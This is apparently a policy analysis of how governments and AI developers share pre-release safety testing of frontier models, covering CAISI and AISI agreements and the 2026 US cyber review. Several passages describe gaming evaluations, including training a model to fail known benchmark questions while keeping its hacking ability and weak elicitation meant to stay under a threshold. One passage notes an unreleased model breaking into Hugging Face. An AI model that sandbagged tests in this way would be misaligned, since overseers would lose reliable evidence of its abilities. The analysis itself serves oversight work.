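A developer's presence throughout helps only if it keeps its tests up to date. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's weapons assessment, traces the company's newest automated test for CB-2 abilities to a system card of 28 May 2026, three months before Mythos 5.1. The reviewers urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outsiders.

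### The developer's motives

If a model helped someone carry out a massacre, its developer could expect lawsuits, new laws and the loss of many customers. Developers sometimes make sacrifices to avoid this. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* gives the example of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Several developers had also added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons.

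But the developer bears only part of the cost of a disaster. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Wren will contribute to an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, and that a month's delay would remove the risk. The delay is worth $1 billion to society on average. Calder can't lose more than the company is worth, say $20 billion, so the delay is worth at most $20 million to its owners. If the month would cost $50 million in lost sales, the owners do better by releasing the model immediately, even if they have estimated the risk correctly and been honest about it.

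The same interest can affect how a company interprets its results. If three chemists disagree about whether a model helped them, the company may be inclined to believe the one who gave it 0. Disclosure is some evidence of good faith. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited Anthropic with revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose, but his favourable view assumed that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

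A developer might also exaggerate the danger of its models. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June 2026 for a legal power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. A government therefore can't correct for a developer's bias by assuming that every model is more dangerous than the developer admits.

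Anthropic (2026) wrote in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a proposal for new laws, that "self-assessment is not enough," but added that a mature system of independent evaluation did not yet exist. The proposal's misuse categories are biological weapons and cyber attack, with no separate category for chemical or nuclear weapons, though a government might choose different categories.

### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

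Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests modelling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. But the FAA has long relied on manufacturers to do much of the checking. Since 2009 Boeing has had a unit of its own employees who examine designs and decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether they meet its rules. The reasons resemble those for relying on AI developers. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft, are numerous and are present throughout the design. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw the unit's roughly 1,500 employees.

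The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically based on readings from one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set off MCAS on a flight in Indonesia and another in Ethiopia. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation experts convened by the FAA, found that the agency knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, but the FAA received information about the system in fragments. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf.

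A House of Representatives committee gave a more damaging account in September 2020. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS fault within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of such employees who responded said they felt potential undue pressure.

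Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, and its staff had noted in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training.

Besides problems with delegation, the House committee found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. A separate panel appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and recommended keeping delegation.

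Congress also kept delegation, but tightened it in December 2020. A new law required the FAA to approve the engineers a manufacturer picks to act on the agency's behalf, required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with those engineers' work. It also barred the FAA from delegating decisions on critical new features until the agency had checked the assumptions about how pilots would respond. The FAA had already taken over the final sign-off of each new MAX in 2019, and began handing some of this work back to Boeing only in September 2025.

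Boeing had a strong incentive to avoid two crashes, which cost it more than $20 billion. It also had the knowledge, the staff and years to test. But it lacked a reliable way to get bad news past the people whose deadlines and contracts that news threatened. AI developers have no obvious protection against the same problem.

### Where the comparison with aviation fails

The FAA was enforcing binding standards. Under its strictest requirement, a failure that would destroy an airliner must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Boeing's mistaken four-second assumption made an MCAS fault seem less serious than a failure that would destroy the plane, so this requirement did not apply. AI developers write their own thresholds, and CAISI has no comparable standard to enforce.

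The FAA could also ground aircraft. It was slow to ground the MAX in March 2019, acting after China and the European Union, but then kept it out of American service for 20 months. CAISI has no such power. The Trump administration did force Anthropic to disable a new model in June 2026, citing security concerns. Sy and Hudgins described the move as unprecedented in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. That intervention was improvised, whereas the FAA has a permanent system that every new airliner must go through.

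Aircraft faults are also easier to discover than faults in AI models. Crash investigators can recover wreckage and flight recorders, while the victims of an attack may never learn that the attacker used a model. Attackers also look for a model's weakest point, whereas an aircraft sensor fails by chance.

The AI arrangement is safer in one respect. Boeing's employees could make findings with the FAA's legal authority, so even their wrong findings counted as official approval. A developer that shares its results with CAISI gets no certificate, though customers may still mistake a government test for approval.

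### Safety for each week of delay

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would compare shared self-assessment with a weak alternative. Suppose Wren has ten dangerous abilities. Calder finds eight during training. CAISI, working alone, would need four weeks to find five. If Calder shared its results, CAISI could spend two weeks on the gaps and find one more. Together they would find nine abilities with a two-week delay, rather than five with a four-week delay.

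If Calder withheld three of its findings, CAISI would start with five and might waste its two weeks looking in the wrong places. CAISI could guard against this better by spending the full four weeks on its own tests while also using Calder's results. That would take two weeks longer than building on Calder's work alone, but CAISI might find what Calder had missed or hidden.

How much delay to accept also depends on what happens if the government doesn't finish testing in time. OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models by a legal deadline, and would let developers release them if CAISI missed it. Khan objects that this rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. Her alternative would add some delay but avoid treating a shortage of government staff as evidence that a model is safe.

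### Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risk

The claim about timing holds for all four kinds of attack, as long as governments get access only near release. The other premises vary.

In tests for biological risk, the developer knows the model best but needs outside specialists to judge its answers. It can hire them, so it does have an advantage in staff as well as computing power. Its motives are the weakest part of the case for relying on its own tests, because most of the harm would fall on others and the results leave a lot of room for interpretation.

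In principle, developers also know best about their models' chemical risks, but they seem to have put less work into testing for them. In a 2025 system card, Anthropic listed ten sets of biological test results over about a dozen pages, while the chemical and nuclear sections both began on the same earlier page. The claim that the developer knows best is therefore weaker here, and outside work such as DualChem is more valuable.

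Governments have less need to rely on developers' own tests for nuclear risk, because the state has the advantage in both knowledge and resources. It holds the secrets needed to recognise a dangerous answer, and most of the cleared experts and classified computers belong to it. Developers' motive to test for this risk is hard to judge. The thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy omit nuclear threats, according to the company's summary of its commitments, but a separate framework that it uses to comply with a California law includes them. The state should lead these tests, and the developer should supply the model.

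The first two premises are strongest for cyber risk. Developers employ skilled programmers, can see attacks in their logs and can check an exploit by running it. Governments still know more about their own networks and about software flaws that their intelligence agencies have kept secret. Developers also have mixed motives, because the skill that makes a model dangerous helps them sell it to companies that want to find flaws in their own software. Unlike in biology, a government can check for itself whether an exploit works by rerunning it on a copy of the target.

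## What the testing agreements ask of each side

Developers and governments can cooperate on testing to different degrees. In *results sharing*, the developer runs the tests and gives the government a report. In *model access*, officials run their own tests on the developer's model. In *joint testing*, both teams work on the same model and exchange methods and findings as they go. One agreement can allow all of these, so two companies with testing agreements may have committed to quite different things.

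### Sharing results: Executive Order 14110

The main American example of results sharing was compulsory. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order's reporting rule applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Companies that intended to train such a model also had to report. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, took about a fifth of the higher figure.

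Companies had to tell the government what training they were doing or planning, who held the model weights, and how they protected those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker. Until NIST had written guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results on whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain or could find and exploit software flaws.

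In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department was using the law to compel these reports. That September the department proposed a rule that would make them quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. His administration called the requirements "unnecessarily burdensome", according to PPC Land.

Officials could learn from these reports that a large training run was coming, which they could not learn from testing a finished model. But the reports could not show how thorough the testing had been. If Calder reported that Wren had failed 38 of 40 hacking tasks, officials could not tell whether the model was weak or had failed because of a one-hour time limit, and they would have no access to the model to repeat the tasks with more time. The order also set no minimum list of tests, so a developer that had never asked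 its model about nerve agents would have had no result to report.

The order required companies to report "on an ongoing basis", but they did not have to wait for the government's reply before releasing a model. PPC Land describes the rule more strictly, as a duty to test models and share the results before public deployment.

### Model access: Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In October 2024 the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. They examined its safeguards and its abilities in biology, cyber attack and software development, and published a joint report on 19 November, four weeks after the release.

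Because the institutes had access to the model, they could use questions that Anthropic hadn't seen, so the company couldn't have trained the model on them or reported only the favorable answers. Officials with access to several developers' models can also run the same test on all of them under the same conditions, which makes the scores much easier to compare than those in system cards.

Testers who reach a model over an online connection see little beyond its answers. They can't read the training records or customers' logs, and they don't learn about experiments the developer abandoned. They also have little time. The two institutes warned that they had worked for a limited period with limited resources, so not finding a dangerous ability was weaker evidence than it would have been after months of work.

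### Joint testing: OpenAI's biological safeguards

From May 2025, AISI's testers attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in two OpenAI products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, while OpenAI's engineers fixed the weaknesses the testers found. OpenAI reported that September that it had given AISI unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, internal guidance on what to block, and a model without its trained refusals. AISI could also see the reasoning of the system that monitored conversations.

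Testers who can read a monitor's reasoning learn why an attack failed and perhaps what small change would have made it succeed, which is hard to discover from a refusal alone. The nuclear classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA depended on similar cooperation.

Joint testing gives the government a less independent check. Suppose CAISI's testers find 12 ways past a model's filter, and the developer blocks all 12. If CAISI repeats the same attacks, the model will pass, but the result shows only that the developer fixed those weaknesses. To estimate how many others remain, CAISI would need new attacks, preferably from people who hadn't helped with the repairs.

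### CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

The agreements of August 2024 were memoranda of understanding, which record what two sides intend to do. Courts normally can't enforce such documents, although the parties can make particular clauses binding, such as those on confidentiality. Under each memorandum, the institute was to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The two sides would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

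NIST did not define "major new model" when it announced the agreements. A developer might reasonably leave out a minor update, but a minor update can include better hacking tools.

CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements. MeriTalk reported that CAISI did this to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, while NIST cited the commerce secretary's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the administration's strategy of July 2025. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". None of these accounts identifies the clauses that changed, so the 2024 description may no longer match what OpenAI and Anthropic have promised.

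### The agreements of May 2026

The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let CAISI test models before release, assess them afterwards and do other research with the companies. Assessment after release matters because a model can become more dangerous once people connect it to new tools. A developer can also change the safeguards, as Anthropic did when it loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026.

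CAISI needs a reduced-safeguard model to learn what a thief could do with a stolen copy, and the public version to learn what help an ordinary customer could get. NIST says developers "frequently" supply reduced-safeguard models, which leaves open whether they must.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where officials can ask questions whose answers are secret. But if secrecy prevents officials from telling Calder's engineers which of Wren's answers was dangerous, the engineers may have to guess or block the whole subject. To run Wren on isolated government computers, Calder would also have to copy the weights onto them, and the weights may be the most valuable thing it owns. NIST did not explain in its announcement how developers supply models for this work.

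Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. When the US AI Safety Institute set up the group in November 2024, its members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, among others. These agencies provide knowledge outside CAISI's focus, such as the Energy Department's expertise in nuclear weapons.

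With more agencies involved, more officials learn what an unreleased model can do. Some of them may want to use it, as the NSA did with Mythos.

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month if all took place after August 2024. The total is weak evidence of how thorough they were, because a week of benchmark runs and a three-month investigation could each count as one. NIST did not say how many took place before release or how many used models with reduced safeguards. The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models* assumed the evaluations came under the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But CAISI had also evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer outside those agreements, so the total may include work that needed no company's permission.

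### What the government offers in return

The companies get free testing by people with access to secret information, and a single office to deal with. Microsoft said CAISI's evaluations would help it stay ahead of risks such as AI-driven cyber attacks (Euronews, 2026). NIST described the resulting changes to products as "voluntary", so Calder could choose not to follow CAISI's advice.

The Next Web suggests that companies may also have cooperated early so they could argue against the need for several draft bills, which would have made evaluation compulsory and let the government impose conditions on release. A company with that motive has a reason to take part, but not necessarily to give CAISI the access that would reveal the most.

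The government also uses the agreements to find out how American models compare with foreign ones. NIST listed "the state of international AI competition" among the subjects the agreements help officials understand. The same test can inform both safety work and international comparisons, but a high hacking score that would worry an official responsible for safety may please one who wants to know whether America is ahead.

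A company that hands over an unreleased model would also want CAISI to keep its secrets and treat it no worse than its rivals. Whether CAISI does so depends partly on the White House. In 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. The Next Web reported that the reason was his link to a company the administration was fighting. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had recently begun receiving informal reports from CAISI's staff, which raised concerns about CAISI's independence.

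### Whether Meta has joined

On 24 June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to government reviews, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*. The Trump administration had been pressing the company by email. *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the story to the *New York Times*, which relied on four people. The title of Hale's (2026) TechRadar report, *We hope to sign the agreement soon*, suggests that an agreement was close at the time.

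Stanciuc links the request both to the review that President Trump's executive order had created three weeks earlier and to the CAISI agreements that Meta's rivals had signed, so it is unclear which commitment officials wanted from Meta. It is also unclear whether Meta has made either one since June.

Meta signed the White House accord in September, but that is a separate document. The commitments with deadlines that Stan listed in December cover internal safety teams, outside auditors, technical controls and board reviews, and they don't include giving CAISI a model.

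### AISI's agreements with developers

British testing also began with a political promise that was not legally binding. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, backed a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release.

The British government has since published broader memoranda with individual companies. It signed one with Anthropic in February 2025, on the day it renamed AISI, and another with OpenAI that July. Both are explicitly non-binding. They deal largely with public services and economic growth, and cover security research only in general terms. For example, OpenAI agreed to share technical information with AISI, but the memorandum doesn't specify how many days AISI will have with the next model.

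In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced a memorandum with AISI, which it described as including the sharing of its models, data and ideas for research on subjects such as how to monitor a model's reasoning. A research partnership like this can last for years and need not be tied to a product launch. AISI may learn a great deal from it about how models work without getting a chance to examine the next model before its release.

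AISI's troubled cyber tests of July 2026 show more about its access than the memoranda do. AISI had turned off important safety filters, so it must have had some control over the models' safeguards. The tests don't show whether developers are required to give AISI that control or choose to grant it case by case.

AISI stated in its approach to evaluations, published in February 2024, that it was not a regulator and would not be responsible for a developer's decision to release a model. The British and American arrangements are alike in this respect.

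### The European Commission and Mythos

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos. PPC Land, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic had told the Commission it needed permission from the US government. The US government generally opposed sharing the model with other governments, so the Commission had to seek its consent as well as Anthropic's. The terms were still unclear on the day of the announcement.

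The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission wanted a clearer idea of the risks. In May, however, The Next Web had reported that the EU was demanding Mythos for European cyber defence. Those aims call for different kinds of access. Officials assessing the risks would want a model with reduced safeguards and time to test it. Defenders would want to run the model on their own networks for months, and might not need to know what an attacker could do with it.

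The Commission had already gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. The discussions with Anthropic show that what a testing body sees can depend on a foreign government's permission, even if the two companies offered the same access.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also demand access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, but that power took effect only on 2 August 2026. The Mythos agreement came two months earlier, when the Commission could only request access.

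### Legal form and published text

| Arrangement | What the developer provides | Legal form | Published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023–2025 | Test results and information about training and security | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | The order is public; companies' reports were confidential |
| CAISI with OpenAI and Anthropic | Access to models before and after release | Memoranda of understanding, since updated | Announcements describe the agreements without reproducing them |
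| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Access to models before and after release | "Agreements" according to NIST; not contracts according to The Next Web | NIST's announcement describes the agreements without reproducing them |
| AISI with developers | Access to models and research cooperation | Voluntary; the government's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are non-binding | Those memoranda are public but don't set detailed terms for testing |
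| European Commission with Anthropic | Access to Mythos | Unclear when the Commission confirmed the agreement | Terms unclear when the Commission confirmed the agreement |

### Terms that remain unclear

A term is *absent* if there is good evidence that an agreement doesn't contain it. It is *not disclosed* if the public descriptions don't mention it, because the full agreement might still contain it. For example, the June 2026 executive order explicitly rules out using its section on frontier models to create a compulsory licence, so a licence is absent from that scheme. The White House finalised the scheme's detailed framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework's terms were therefore not disclosed at that point, and outsiders could not safely conclude that a particular duty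 was absent.

NIST's announcement of the CAISI agreements gives no minimum period of access. The separate review under the June order allows up to 30 days. A short period can lower a model's score and rule out some testing methods entirely. For example, testers would struggle to recruit volunteers, run a human uplift trial and grade the resulting plans in two weeks.

The announcement also does not specify which version of a model a company must supply. Suppose Calder sends CAISI a copy of Wren on 1 March, continues training it and releases the final version on 20 March. CAISI will have tested a model that no customer uses. Calder could reduce the problem by also sending the final version, or at least telling CAISI what had changed, but neither side has disclosed any requirement to do so.

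Whether the agreements require companies to report bad results is also undisclosed. NIST wrote that the agreements support "information-sharing", which could cover everything in Calder's test records or only what Calder chooses to send. If Calder's biologists found a dangerous ability that CAISI's testers had missed, CAISI might never learn of it. The Next Web points out that CAISI has no power to subpoena the records. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report their red-team results, but since it was revoked, CAISI has depended on what companies have agreed to share.

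CAISI has no legal power to delay a model's release, but Calder could still have promised to wait until CAISI finished its tests. It has not been disclosed whether any of the five companies has made such a promise, and CAISI might have no way to enforce one.

Whether the findings are published seems to vary by case. The American and British institutes published their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models. But some of CAISI's first 40 or so evaluations were of unreleased models, which NIST did not name. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full report could show readers how to bypass a safeguard. However, NIST's announcement doesn't show whether a company can veto a report or only ask CAISI to remove dangerous details and trade secrets.

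The Next Web reported that companies could withdraw from the agreements at any time, but it did not quote a clause. An agreement might require a month's notice, or oblige CAISI to delete its copy of a model and keep the results secret after the company leaves. Those details would matter most in a dispute. If Calder could withdraw on the day CAISI found something alarming, it could stop further tests when they were most needed, although officials would still know what they had already seen.

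## The US review of models before release since June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a review of unreleased models that is separate from CAISI's agreements with companies. The review covers only hacking, and the NSA has more say in it than CAISI does. The order is public, but the detailed rules officials wrote under it are secret, so much of what outsiders know about the review comes from leaks.

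### Section 3, clause by clause

Under Section 3 of the order, the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, had 60 days to set up the review. They had to consult several other officials, including the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body. The White House text does not mention CAISI itself.

Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. Read strictly, this means the director decides where the threshold lies, while a later clause leaves it to "the Federal Government" to decide whether a particular model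 meets it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads the order as giving the NSA director both decisions. She objects that nobody outside could then catch a mistake.

Clause (b) requires the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect the developer's secrets and guard against insider theft. The developer can also work with officials to choose *trusted partners*, organisations that receive the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, banks and power companies. The order contains no criteria for choosing these partners and doesn't say how to resolve a disagreement between the developer and officials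 over whom to include.

Under clause (c), section 3 does not authorise a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. An article in Just Security points out that the administration would have needed a statute to create one lawfully, and the order cites none. The clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws, and ten days after the order was signed the administration used export controls against Anthropic. Critics on the left and right therefore call the review licensing in practice, as in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

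The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. If officials kept Wren for 45 days, Calder could not sue them for breaking the order's 30-day limit, although it could presumably end a voluntary arrangement.

### When the 30 days run

Under the order, the government gets up to 30 days of access to a model before its release "to other trusted partners", a phrase that makes the government the first of the partners. News reports often place the 30 days before public release instead, as *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) does. Suppose Calder gives officials access to Wren on 1 March and they use the full 30 days. The hospitals and banks chosen as partners get the model on 31 March, and ordinary customers get it later. The order does not limit how long the partners' stage can last.

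The order allows access for "up to 30 days" but sets no minimum, so two days would also comply. It doesn't specify whether others may have the model at the same time. *Complaint* (2026), filed by Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for the framework's text, describes the government's access as exclusive, though this is the group's own reading. If it is right, Britain's AISI and outside evaluators such as METR might have to wait for the US government to finish. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the sharing of models with foreign governments as unresolved.

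A draft of the order from May would have given officials 90 days for testing. According to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, an article on the forum LessWrong, the president declined to sign that draft, which was otherwise almost identical to the final order. The longer period would have given officials time to elicit a model's capabilities more thoroughly and to repeat their tests after the developer fixed a problem.

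But developers now release models so often that 90-day reviews would overlap. Anthropic published its system cards for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a 90-day review of the newer model would have had to start by 1 September at the latest. A long review also delays access for the partners who are supposed to use the model for defence. Meanwhile, attackers could be using a rival's model with similar capabilities if one is already on sale.

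### Why "covered" does not mean "dangerous"

The benchmarks measure only cyber ability, so a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI can still test such a model for biological and chemical risks if the developer has an agreement with it.

The trusted-partner scheme suits cyber risk better than other misuse risks. A bank that gets early access to a hacking model can use it to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals have the same tool. A hospital with early access to a model that has deep knowledge of viruses could not remove the danger in the same way, because vaccines and treatments take far longer to prepare than a software update.

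### A developer that is unsure

The review depends on developers to assess their own models first, because the order doesn't give officials a right to inspect every new model. A developer has to notice that its model may qualify and then approach officials, but the threshold is classified. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, companies wanted to know early which of their models were likely to fall under the framework. Even if the NSA told a few employees with security clearances the threshold, they could not share it with the colleagues who build and test the model, most of whom have no clearance.

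Suppose Calder's model Wren succeeds in 60% of the company's own hacking tests, up from 40% for its predecessor. Calder can't convert either figure to the NSA's scale, because it doesn't know the NSA's questions or pass mark. Other companies' public ratings don't help much. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyber ability, but the NSA's threshold could be higher or lower than OpenAI's.

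A careful company would ask whether Wren is covered even if it thought the chance was fairly small. If Wren turns out not to be covered, Calder has lost a little time and shown officials an unreleased product. But if Wren is covered and Calder hasn't asked, the NSA learns about a powerful hacking tool at the same time as everyone else.

Calder would also have to decide when to ask whether Wren is covered. Suppose it plans to give the model to its partners on 1 April, asks on 20 March and learns on 25 March that the model is covered. A full review would then last until 24 April, more than three weeks after the planned date. Asking in January could have avoided the delay, but the answer would have applied to a half-trained model and might have been wrong by March.

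Companies that have been through the process before have an advantage over new ones because they can use past decisions to estimate roughly where the threshold lies. If one of Calder's models scored 50% on Calder's own tests and was not covered, and another scored 65% and was covered, Calder can guess that the threshold is between those scores. A less scrupulous developer could use the same knowledge to keep its model's measured ability just below the threshold.

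### A developer that prefers not to ask

Calder might prefer not to know whether Wren is above the threshold. The order does not require it to ask or penalize it for not asking. If Wren later turned out to be above the threshold, Calder could truthfully say that nobody had told it where the threshold was.

Calder could also deliberately put little effort into elicitation, so that it had no reason to ask. The system card could then accurately report the resulting low score. If an outsider later got much better results, this would show that the testing was weak, but not that Calder had intended it to be.

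After release, the NSA could test Wren through an ordinary customer account. But it would be testing the version with safeguards, and the partners would have lost the chance to fix their systems before the public got the model.

A developer may still have good reasons to take part. The NSA may know about dangers that the company can't see, and the government may treat a company worse next time if a release surprises it. According to an article on Mondaq, which publishes lawyers' commentary, the risk of national security scrutiny and reputational damage could make participation nearly compulsory in practice. Those risks probably matter more to a large company with federal contracts than to a start-up little known to officials.

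### The framework of August 2026

A White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before then, while Semafor reported that those companies and Meta had yet to see the details. Both could be right if the text changed after the companies commented.

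The government has since confirmed that the document exists. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, summarises an official index of withheld records. The index lists a seven-page file called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Unnamed people who spoke to journalists are the public's only source for most of the contents.

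| Feature of the review | Basis |
|---|---|
| Up to 30 days of government access, with protection for companies' secrets | Published text of the order |
| Early access for trusted partners | Published text of the order; the government's index, according to Bot Mutiny |
| Covers only closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks | Reports based on unnamed sources, according to Nolan |
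| No clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk" | One unnamed person familiar with the briefing, who spoke to Nolan |
| Companies submit versions as close to launch-ready as possible | Reports based on unnamed sources, according to Nolan |
| Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review | Reports based on unnamed sources, according to Nolan |
| Models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them | Reports based on unnamed sources, according to Nolan |
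| Limits on employees' access to the model during the review | An Axios report that Nolan quotes |

The undefined terms could change which models the review covers. The order's only test is whether a model's cyber ability passes the threshold. If "state-of-the-art" means the best available, a model that reached the same ability three months after its rivals might be exempt, although it would be just as useful to an attacker.

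Asking for near-final versions makes officials more likely to test the model customers will use, but it also means they see the model late, when the developer's staff may have been using it for weeks. Models can do damage during that time. In July, models that OpenAI was still testing internally, at least one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face.

Nolan quotes Axios as reporting that "employees would be limited from accessing models", and she takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the company would have less chance to misuse or lose control of the model during the review, but its engineers might also find it harder to fix any problems the reviewers discovered. However, "employees" could also refer to government staff.

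### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. Axios' sources said officials discussed them at the August meetings, which Nvidia staff attended, but the sources did not say what was decided. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

Some people thought the exclusion would help developers trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Others feared it would push customers towards closed models that looked "government-approved". Which effect is larger probably depends on the customer, because a hospital might care about a government review but a hobbyist probably would not.

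Excluding open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. A developer can't recall published weights, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that, according to Nolan, worry US officials most. But those companies would have been unlikely to volunteer for a review run by the NSA. US officials can download the Chinese models after release and remove the safeguards without asking permission, so they mainly lose the chance to learn about dangers before release.

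### Which models the government has reviewed

Officials were already examining models before the framework was ready. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress, the company said it was limiting the launch at the government's request. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. On 21 July Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, Forlini reported.

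The government's index provides the best evidence that the review continued after August. It lists 27 emails and a letter to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, naming trusted partners that officials had cleared to receive "a covered model" before release. Officials had apparently designated at least one model, and they were still clearing partners almost seven weeks after the date on the framework.

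The index does not name the models or the companies. The earliest message came the day before GPT-5.6's limited launch, so it may well have been about that model. OpenAI also released Astra during the period, on 3 September, but the date alone doesn't show that Astra was reviewed. The 28 messages may cover fewer than 28 models, because officials may have written several times about the same one.

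These messages are about who could use a model. Neither they nor the launch of GPT-5.6 reveals what the government found in its tests. Officials may have found a weakness that OpenAI fixed in those 13 days, or they may have found nothing.

The public may learn less about test results in future. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (U.S. Senate, 2026). The letter does not confirm those reports.

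### Reasons for keeping the rules secret

A realistic hacking benchmark may include unfixed software flaws, so publishing it could give attackers a list of targets. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the threshold which abilities the NSA finds hard to defend against. Companies also have secrets to protect. The government says the names of the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists, which rivals would like to see.

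Published tests would also be easier to cheat on. A developer hoping to avoid this review would want its model to score low. If it knew the questions, it could train the model to get those questions wrong while leaving its hacking ability intact.

All of these are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, and most are good reasons to keep the threshold secret. They apply much less to the procedure, such as how to submit a model, what "state-of-the-art" means, who sees the results and what a developer can do if it disagrees with them.

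The order makes a similar distinction by classifying the benchmarking process but not the framework. In August a White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share a document with everyone just because it was unclassified. That may be true, but it doesn't explain what harm publication would do.

### Reasons for publishing them

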